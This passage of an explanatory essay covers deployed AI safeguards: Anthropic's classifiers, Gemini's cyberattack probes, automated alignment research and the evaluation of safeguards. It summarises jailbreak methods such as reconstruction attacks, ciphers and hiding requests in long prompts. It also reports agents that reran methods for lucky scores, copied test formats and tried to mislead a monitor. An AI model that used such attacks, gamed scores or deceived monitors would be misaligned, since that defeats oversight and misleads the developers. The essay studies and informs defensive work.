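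The team used this data to train an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote, the output classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If the estimate went above a threshold, the answer stopped. Checking only the finished answer would have delayed the response for every user.

The prototype was hard to break. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, with up to $15,000 offered for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It was also expensive, because the team had built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 announcement of the classifiers that such a system might be safer but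 impractical to deploy.

The testing also exposed an ordinary software error that improving the output classifier would not have fixed. For a time, users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

For the revised version, the team wrote a much longer list of harmless content, varied the training examples more, reset the thresholds and switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version had a 0.38% refusal rate, added just under 24% to computing costs and cut the success rate of the automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

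These figures made deployment look realistic, but the 0.38% needs qualifying. It is the increase in refusals over the unguarded model, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and was not statistically significant. The revised version's rules were also narrower, covering only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is more than four times 0.38% but still far below 44%.

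Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025. It held for five days against 339 participants. On the last two days, four people got through all eight questions. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question. Participants used ciphers and role-play, and replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Unlike a real attacker, they also had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was detailed enough.

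In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind as part of its ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-3 is the level in the company's safety policy for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but couldn't rule it out. It knew from the public test that determined people could get past the classifiers, so it also relied on monitoring and a bounty programme for new jailbreaks.

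### The cheaper successor

Attackers kept finding ways around the pair of classifiers. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden question into pieces, hides them in something like a file of computer code, and tells the model to put them together and answer. The pieces don't trigger the input classifier. Such tricks also make the model less accurate. When the team tried two of them on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference was worrying because it suggested that attackers could find a trick that reduced accuracy even less.

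The exchange classifier made these attacks harder because it could catch the model putting the pieces together. Under the older design, four jailbreaks had got the model to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one did so under the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier used 1.5 times as much compute as the older design. The next changes reduced this to about 28% of the older design's compute in the first two-stage version and 3.5% in the final system. If the older design still added roughly 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

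Much of this saving came from routine engineering. The first two-stage version cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut the cost to a third on its own. The probe accounts for most of the later saving, and it required some research. Its training labels covered whole exchanges, but it had to judge an answer while the model was still writing it. Harmful answers often begin harmlessly, and a probe that learned to treat such openings as suspicious would stop many good answers. The team therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

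Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% in the final system, which the team measured between December 2025 and January 2026, but most of that fall came before the new design. The team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the exchange classifier and the first two-stage version refused slightly less than the final system. In red-teaming, testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. That is the lowest rate of the four designs, but it rests on a single case and could easily change.

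### What broke in Gemini's probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set out to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to classify because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one, and both can resemble ordinary programming requests. Checking every prompt with a second language model as capable as Gemini might double the cost of running Gemini, while a probe adds almost nothing to that cost.

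Gemini's activations represent each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the token. It then averages these scores over the prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that known attacks score high and harmless prompts score low.

The team trained its probes on short prompts, but people can give Gemini about a million tokens at once, such as several whole code libraries. The team tested the probes on long inputs by hiding short harmful requests in huge amounts of harmless code. The averaging probe missed 99% of these requests.

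Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and 50 of them make up a harmful request. If each harmful token scores +10 and each of the others −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did well on short prompts but also failed on long ones.

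| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Using only the highest scores prevents dilution but causes false alarms, since among a million harmless tokens a few will nearly always look suspicious. Kramár and colleagues got the best balance by averaging over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and taking the highest of those averages, so that a short harmful passage can raise the alarm but a single strange token usually can't. Anthropic's averaging over 16 tokens serves much the same purpose.

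Training on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. Developers pay that cost again each time they train a probe for a new model, so the design trained on short prompts is more practical even though its results are slightly worse.

Other differences between training data and real use remained a problem. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks, so a classifier that uses more compute helps but doesn't solve the problem. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much against attackers who adapt to the defence.

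The team also had to decide how cautious the probe should be. They set its threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. They gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity, because they were willing to inconvenience those users occasionally.

Finally, the researchers combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear cases and passed Flash the roughly 8% for which its score was inconclusive. Together they made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini for its users. The error rates come from test sets and may well differ on live traffic.

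### How two stages reduce false alarms

Both companies ended up with a first stage that uses little compute and a second that uses more. To see why, suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and about 100 million harmless ones. A single classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will block 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose the service instead uses two stages. The first catches 98% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and it passes these 98 harmful and roughly one million harmless requests to the second. The second stage catches 97% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, so the service still blocks about 95 harmful requests but only about 5,000 harmless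 ones.

| | Single classifier | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 95 | About 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 100,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | About 1 in 1,050 | About 1 in 54 |

The second stage can also use a lot of compute, because it runs only on the requests that the first stage passes on. If the first stage uses 1% of the compute needed to answer a request, the second uses 20%, and about one request in a hundred is passed on, the total overhead is 1% plus 20% of 1%, or about 1.2%. Running the second stage on every request would use 20%. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which would give an overhead of about 2.1% at the same compute per request.

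The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the second stage is no more likely to wrongly flag a request because the first stage did. A developer who measures a 0.5% false alarm rate for the second stage on general traffic can't be sure of the same rate on the requests that reach it, because the first stage has already flagged them. A chemistry student's harmless question, for example, may trigger both classifiers. If the second stage wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless requests it received, the service would block about 50,000 of them a day instead of 5,000.

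A two-stage cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it, so a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. The total number of misses is therefore smaller if both stages tend to miss the same harmful requests than if they miss different ones. An attacker also needs to fool only one stage, and the first, which uses less compute, is usually the easier target. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage of their early cascade to flag the vast majority of the attacks their testers had collected.

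Their evidence that a probe picks up what a text classifier misses comes from about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. Testers designed all of these exchanges to get harmful answers, so the evidence doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier make the same mistakes on harmless questions.

### Automating the research

Much of this work involved trying, measuring and changing designs, and AI systems can do some of that. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that performed about as well as the team's own. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, but the scoring counted a missing answer as a success, so the system sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the server. The researchers had to fix the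 scoring to get meaningful results.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner automated a larger part of the process in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten known problems in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks and invented facts. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. The agents read the research literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and shared the result with one another before trying again.

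The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On each test, this was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

so a model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap. The agents had three to five tests for each problem, and the overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. This discouraged methods that did well on one test and nothing else. The agents never saw the test questions. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run. The researchers kept one more test per problem hidden, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

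The agents improved the scores on all ten problems, and the top method for each also beat the original model on the hidden test. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations run with Petri, an automated auditing tool.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The results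 do suggest that agents can produce promising candidates cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a test into their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as a success, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might succeed.

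All ten problems already had good tests, which is largely why they were suitable for automation. The long-prompt failure in Gemini's probes was different, because someone had to realise that long prompts might be a problem and build a test for them before an agent could have a score to improve.

The check on general abilities was also much looser than a product would need. Because each test had only a few hundred questions, a method could lower a score by up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance. A company would hesitate to release a model that had become that much worse at doing what customers asked.

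In an experiment closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time the agent had to address all ten problems together, and the researchers also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It needed only about 2,400 training examples.

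That result still depends on how well an audit predicts behaviour in use. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can change a model's behaviour. Before using one of these methods, a developer would have to repeat the tests on the finished model, then find out how often it refused or mishandled ordinary requests from real users.

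## Why do many safety results never reach a product?

Human feedback, Anthropic's classifiers and Gemini's probes all came from researchers at companies that had products or soon would. Much safety research starts instead in universities, non-profits or company teams with no product in mind. A good deal of it leads to a paper but not a product, though nobody seems to have counted how much. The reasons are easier to document, and the best-known case involves a method that many people in the field wanted to succeed.

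### Losing to a simpler method

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a mix of a few "features" from a very large set, then rebuild the original activations from those features. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept a person can recognise.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared the autoencoders with linear probes on the raw activations. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as a phrase that occurs in most of the harmful examples. A detector built from a few meaningful autoencoder features might avoid this and so work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

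Detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, which was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit its own training data, and one that used about twenty fit the data but did clearly worse on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave basic work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool and had found them fairly helpful for noticing flaws in datasets.

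Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets. They expected sparse autoencoders to help most when the task was difficult, so they tested them with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average in all of these conditions. Simple methods also did about as well as the autoencoders' features at finding flaws in datasets. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare against.

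Few earlier studies had made that comparison carefully. Most scored an autoencoder on measures such as how accurately it rebuilt the activations, which may be weak evidence that its features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. In the conference version, three of the four designs tested accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

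A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, so comparing detectors doesn't test whether sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody had thought to label, which should be their main strength. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks. But a product team that needs to detect harmful prompts already knows what it is looking for, so it has little reason to use a more complicated detector that catches less, even if researchers could learn something about the model from the features.

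### Working only on the test data

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a publicly downloadable classifier for harmful prompts and answers. Meta scored how well it balanced catching harmful text against raising false alarms, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from Meta's own test set, but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of about 10,000 messages from real users of an open chatbot. Two older moderation services scored even lower on ToxicChat, OpenAI's at 0.588 and Google's Perspective at 0.532.

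Part of this drop comes from the measure, which tends to fall when harmful messages are rarer, and only about 7% of ToxicChat is toxic. Its labellers also had their own idea of what counts as toxic. But a classifier in a product faces rare cases and disagreements about definitions too. Zi Lin and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built ToxicChat because earlier test sets came mostly from social media, and people talk to chatbots differently. The probes that missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt failed for a similar reason, but Google's researchers found the problem before release and could fix it.

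Errors on real inputs also affect some users more than others. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites papers from six conferences which found that toxicity classifiers, hate-speech classifiers and methods for making models less toxic harm some groups of users, especially speakers of African American English. An average benchmark score can hide these differences.

A larger benchmark would help only partly. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that even tests billed as "in the wild" consist of failures someone has already noticed and labelled, often in older models. Beyond a company's own chatbot, other businesses use the same model through a programming interface, retrain it, connect it to their own data, and may leave out the chatbot's guardrails. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or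 how well those businesses use guardrails.

Another uncertainty is whether methods tested on small models will work on frontier models. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found methods that also worked on somewhat larger models, but even those models were far smaller than a frontier model.

### Nobody to keep it running

A company that adopts a detector has to collect labelled data for it, connect it to the product, deal with complaints about false alarms, and test it again whenever the model changes. By then, the researchers who invented it have usually moved on to another paper. Hardly anyone publishes an account of a detector that no team would adopt, so there are few records of these failures.

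An owner's role is easier to see when the owner withdraws. Google plans to end Perspective, its service in the comparison above, after 2026. Perspective scores text for toxicity free of charge. Websites have used it for years to moderate comments, and researchers have used it to measure how toxic language models are. The research behind it will still be sound, but everyone who relied on the scores will have to find a replacement and set their thresholds again.

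A safeguard can also take more work to maintain than a research result suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an audit that tested whether sparse autoencoder features that seemed to match a known concept were causally connected to it. In one realistic set-up, 77% of the matched features appeared to be ones where acting on the feature would mean acting on noise. Five others worked for either monitoring the model or steering it, but not both. A second run of the analysis changed every exact count, though the general conclusions held.

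The paper recommends repeating the causal tests each time developers retrain the autoencoder, tying each autoencoder to one exact version of the model, and using its features only to choose cases for closer review. This is reasonable advice, but a company that releases several models a year would have to pay for the work each time, and it still shouldn't rely on the resulting signal to block anything.

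Many of the organisations that would have to do such work are customers of the AI companies. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by someone who works at a software company, argues that every organisation using AI needs its own named people responsible for safety, because the risks depend on where and how it uses the model. The essay reports that 70% of banking firms use AI agents in some way, while fewer than 12% describe their governance of those agents as well defined and properly resourced. These figures make it likely that many organisations have nobody whose job is to find and maintain new safety methods, though they don't show that any particular safeguard failed for lack of an owner, and the author has an interest in the conclusion.

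Banks have faced this problem before. In 2011, after the financial crisis, American regulators issued guidance that made banks responsible for the quantitative models they used, even those built by other firms. The regulators also told banks to have each model challenged by people who understood its limits and were independent of its builders.

### What outsiders can't see

Developers have several kinds of data that independent researchers mostly lack. Strauss and colleagues list reports of safety incidents, logs of what users ask and how the model responds, the data and methods that shaped the model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Companies publish summaries of some of this, and some universities partner with them, but the researchers often need the company's approval to publish.

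This makes it hard for outsiders to finish a safeguard. Anthropic had the user traffic it needed to measure how often its classifiers refused ordinary requests. A university group with an equally good classifier would have to test it on a public collection such as WildChat, and couldn't tell a company how many of its customers the classifier would annoy. The group would also have to guess what real misuse looks like, since the clearest examples are in reports the company doesn't publish.

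Developers also see only part of how their models are used. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered the company's own app but not businesses using the programming interface. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* adds that developers can't see how customers use their models on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service.

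Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to AI companies' usage data, partly modelled on the disclosure of financial trades. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies would get some legal protection, because people could sue them over bias or privacy leaks that the logs might reveal. Strauss and colleagues expect the extra cost to be minimal, since companies already collect these records. That seems optimistic, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company that removes enough detail to protect them may also remove what a researcher needs to recognise misuse.

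### Counting the papers

Two groups have tried to measure how much research deals with AI systems in use. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper among institutions according to each institution's share of the authors.

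The researchers then searched the titles and abstracts of the generative-AI papers for high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts. These subjects appeared in 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, although filters are among the most widely used safeguards.

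The 4% figure is rough. Keywords identify a paper's subject, not the source of its evidence, so the count includes laboratory experiments on persuasion but misses studies of live traffic that use none of the chosen words. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify the papers on testing and evaluation. The models labelled some 15–35% as dealing substantively with systems after release, but left many papers unclassified. The database also lacks the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

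Silva and Oduro surveyed a larger set of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They mainly studied how safety research treats race, and their figures on deployment are a side result. They used a language model to classify each paper by field and type of evidence, based on its title and abstract, and identified 2,182 safety papers.

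| Kind of evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 17 safety papers drew on a deployed system and about 9 audited one. The same language model put 124 papers in a category for safeguards, so most researchers who wrote about safeguards apparently did so without using evidence from a deployed one. A few wrong labels would noticeably change counts this small. Silva and Oduro checked many of their labels against a second model, but the agreement figures in their main results are for other labels, such as whether a paper mentions harm to people. An abstract may also leave out a deployed system that the paper discusses. The comparison with ethics papers is more convincing than the exact percentages, because the same method found evidence from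 deployed systems six times as often in those papers.

Neither count includes the documents in which companies are most likely to describe working safeguards. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, and Silva and Oduro left out preprints and industry reports. Both counts also end before January 2026, when the papers on Anthropic's more efficient classifiers and Gemini's probes appeared. Neither includes unpublished work, which may have increased. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it was holding results back from competitors or because its researchers had moved to product work.

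The counts also don't show which results companies later used. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences would have counted as research with no connection to a deployed system, but most of the chatbots people use today rely on its method.

### How outside work gets used

Some developers publish whole safeguards that others can run. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, built Llama Guard into a service that checks prompts and answers in its customers' AI applications. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that read a written policy and a piece of text and reason about whether the text breaks the policy, so a business can change its rules without retraining the models. OpenAI said that the chat platform Discord was among the organisations that tried the models early, but this does not show that Discord uses them regularly. Both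 safeguards came from large AI developers, so they mostly show how a developer's work reaches smaller companies. A university could release a classifier in the same way, but it would have less training data.

Government institutes can get access to a company's systems that few other outsiders have. In September 2025 Anthropic described how testers from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had attacked its classifiers. Anthropic gave them versions of its models with and without protection and let them see the classifiers' scores. One universal jailbreak they found led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single weakness. Anthropic chose what to disclose, but this is a clear case of outside findings changing a running system, and it depended on the access the testers were given.

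Specialist firms sell safeguards as products and are responsible for keeping them up to date, which a customer doesn't get from a research paper. Engineers at Dropbox, the file-storage company, said in 2024 that they were using Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, to protect their AI features from prompts designed to manipulate the model.

Companies also hire the researchers. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between companies and universities, but noted that people constantly move between them. Joshua Engels, for example, was one of the two lead authors of the 2025 paper in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. He did that work in a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He later co-authored the paper on Gemini's probes, which are closely related to the simple methods that had done better. The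 papers don't show that the first result led to the second, but the months he had spent trying and failing to beat linear probes gave him relevant experience for helping Google build them.

### Slow value or no value?

Basic researchers can reply, much as Bush did, that low uptake is not a fault in their work, because nobody can predict when a use will turn up. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes a modest version of this case. It argues that people with a promising direction can reasonably continue, because some future form of sparse autoencoder might help people understand, monitor and control models even though the current ones haven't.

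Useful research can take years to reach a product, but the same defense could be made for projects that will never help anyone. A line of work that is merely slow should get better at harder tasks along the way. Learning from human feedback took years to reach a chatbot, but in the meantime it moved from games to language models, where researchers could see its faults and correct them. With sparse autoencoders, researchers could report better reconstruction scores while the features failed to help with practical tasks. If new autoencoder designs recovered many more of the true features in artificial data, or found something in a real model that simpler methods had missed, that would be evidence of slow progress.

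Research that aims only at understanding needs a test other than beating a baseline. A correct explanation of how a model works should let researchers predict what the model will do in situations they haven't yet examined. It should also let them predict when a safety method will stop working, which is one of Leo Gao's reasons for wanting full understanding. Researchers could write down these predictions in advance for others to check. An explanation that fits only the examples it came from would fail this test, even if it might be useful.

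To learn how often a whole field's results get used, someone would have to follow a set of them over time, including the forgotten ones. Human feedback is a misleading guide because people remember it for its success. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for medicine in 2003. They took 101 papers, published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, that had promised a new treatment or means of prevention. About twenty years later, 27 of the promised technologies had led to at least one published randomised trial, five were licensed for clinical use, and only one was widely used.

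A similar study of AI safety could take the papers from 2020 that proposed a practical method, look for those methods in system cards and public code, and ask developers about the rest. Six years is short by medical standards, so a method that nobody had adopted might still be adopted later. There would be a stronger case for abandoning it if it had also stopped improving on harder tests.

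## How can anyone tell whether a safeguard works?

A safeguard that stops every attack looks the same from outside as one that nobody has seriously attacked, because in both cases no harm comes to light. To tell them apart, someone has to attack the safeguard deliberately and record what happens. In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a procedure for this, *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*. It has five steps:

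1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and who might attempt it.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence of how well they work.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

Before deciding whether to launch, a developer plans how it will reassess its safeguards later, because it has to justify the claim that they will keep working, and good results from before the launch can't do that alone.

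### Saying what the safeguard must prevent

Most companies start with a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks. The Institute advises them to rewrite this as a requirement that the safeguards must prevent such use. The new wording makes the developer, not just the user, responsible if the safeguards fail.

The requirement should also name the people the safeguards have to stop. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through the whole procedure for an imaginary developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm. Their attacker is a novice who has little or no relevant experience, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A safeguard that stops such people could still fail against a well-funded laboratory.

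Evaluators also need a defined threshold to check results against, and companies rarely supply one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score, and the criteria are demanding for such a young industry.

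The description of the safeguards has to cover every way the company offers the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major way of deploying a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. For example, Astra's limits on writing exploits are far looser for authorised defenders than for other users, so a single average across both groups would be misleading.

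### Four kinds of evidence

A fixed test set is a list of harmful and harmless prompts that evaluators run through a safeguard in the same way each time. Because the prompts stay the same, evaluators can see whether a new version is better than the old one and whether it causes more false alarms. But the results are poor evidence of how the safeguard will handle prompts unlike those on the list. Llama Guard did much worse on messages from real chatbot users than on Meta's own test prompts, even though the people who wrote those messages could not have studied Llama Guard to look for its weaknesses.

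Expert red-teaming is closer to a real attack, because testers can change their approach when something fails. Breaking the safeguard proves that it has a weakness, but failing to break it shows only that these testers couldn't find one with the time and information they had. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers survived a paid testing programme before experts outside the programme broke it.

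Clymer and colleagues therefore say the red team's members should be more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, earn large sums for succeeding, and own no shares in the company. The developer can make the same routine repairs after the red team's attacks as after anyone else's, but it shouldn't otherwise train the safeguards on those attacks, because the safeguards might then work well only against these testers.

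Each tester's results are plotted as a curve showing how many harmful requests they had completed after a given number of hours. An answer counts fully only if it is as helpful as an unprotected model's. Account bans would make these curves erratic, so instead of banning testers, the imaginary developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which a separate team estimates.

Software companies have long used bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Bounties can bring in more people to test a safeguard, and they can continue after release. In September 2025 the Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

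The terms of these programmes limit what a lack of reports can prove. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave, describes what the two companies require for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades their reports by criteria they can't see, and they can't publish anything without its consent. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, so he knows the process well but also has a stake in how it changes. If such a bounty attracts few reports, the safeguard may be strong, or the company may have admitted few people who could break it. Some people who find jailbreaks may also sell them elsewhere. For this reason, the developer described by Clymer and colleagues watches black-market prices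 and buys any jailbreak that a novice might be able to afford.

Production monitoring covers real users, including those who do things no tester imagined. It gives the best evidence on false alarms, but it records only the attacks the monitor catches. To estimate how many it misses, staff would have to review conversations it didn't flag. If one in 100,000 of those is harmful, they would read about 100,000 to find one. A second monitor could narrow the search, though it might miss the same attacks.

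Developers can also test a monitor with staged attacks, but the choice of attack strategy can make the results misleading. The AI Security Institute published a case study of this problem in November 2026.

### What 300 clean attempts can prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard, and it stops them all. If the safeguard's true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

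p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean about 100 failures in 10,000 attempts. The upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts without a failure, so the testers would need about 30,000 such attempts to bring it down to one in 10,000.

The calculation also requires attempts that are independent and similar to those the safeguard will face in use, which red-team attempts rarely are. Suppose ten testers each tried 30 small variations of their own idea. If all the variations of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts are closer to ten independent ones. The upper bound after ten independent attempts that all fail is about 26%.

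Real attackers make it harder to tell whether a safeguard works because they learn from failure and share successful methods. Once someone publishes a method, the next thousand attempts may all use it, and the safeguard's failure rate can rise from almost zero to almost 100% within a day. Many published defences have failed when testers adapted their attacks to them.

Anthropic's testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on its newest classifiers. By the same kind of calculation, the upper bound would be about one in 42,000. But each tester's attempts built on earlier ones, so that figure is a poor guide to how often a determined person would succeed. The number of hours a skilled person needs to find a way through is more informative, and it can be compared with the time an attacker would be willing to spend.

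### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one broad claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. In the misuse example, the broad claim is that the AI assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of risk. Clymer and colleagues support it with three smaller claims: the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices in one particular way, the safeguards and the developer's policies keep that risk below the limit, and both will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

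Most of the work goes into the claim about keeping risk below the limit, for which the developer has to turn hours of red-teaming into an estimate of harm. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who puts in time t. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference, called uplift, is the harm the assistant adds.

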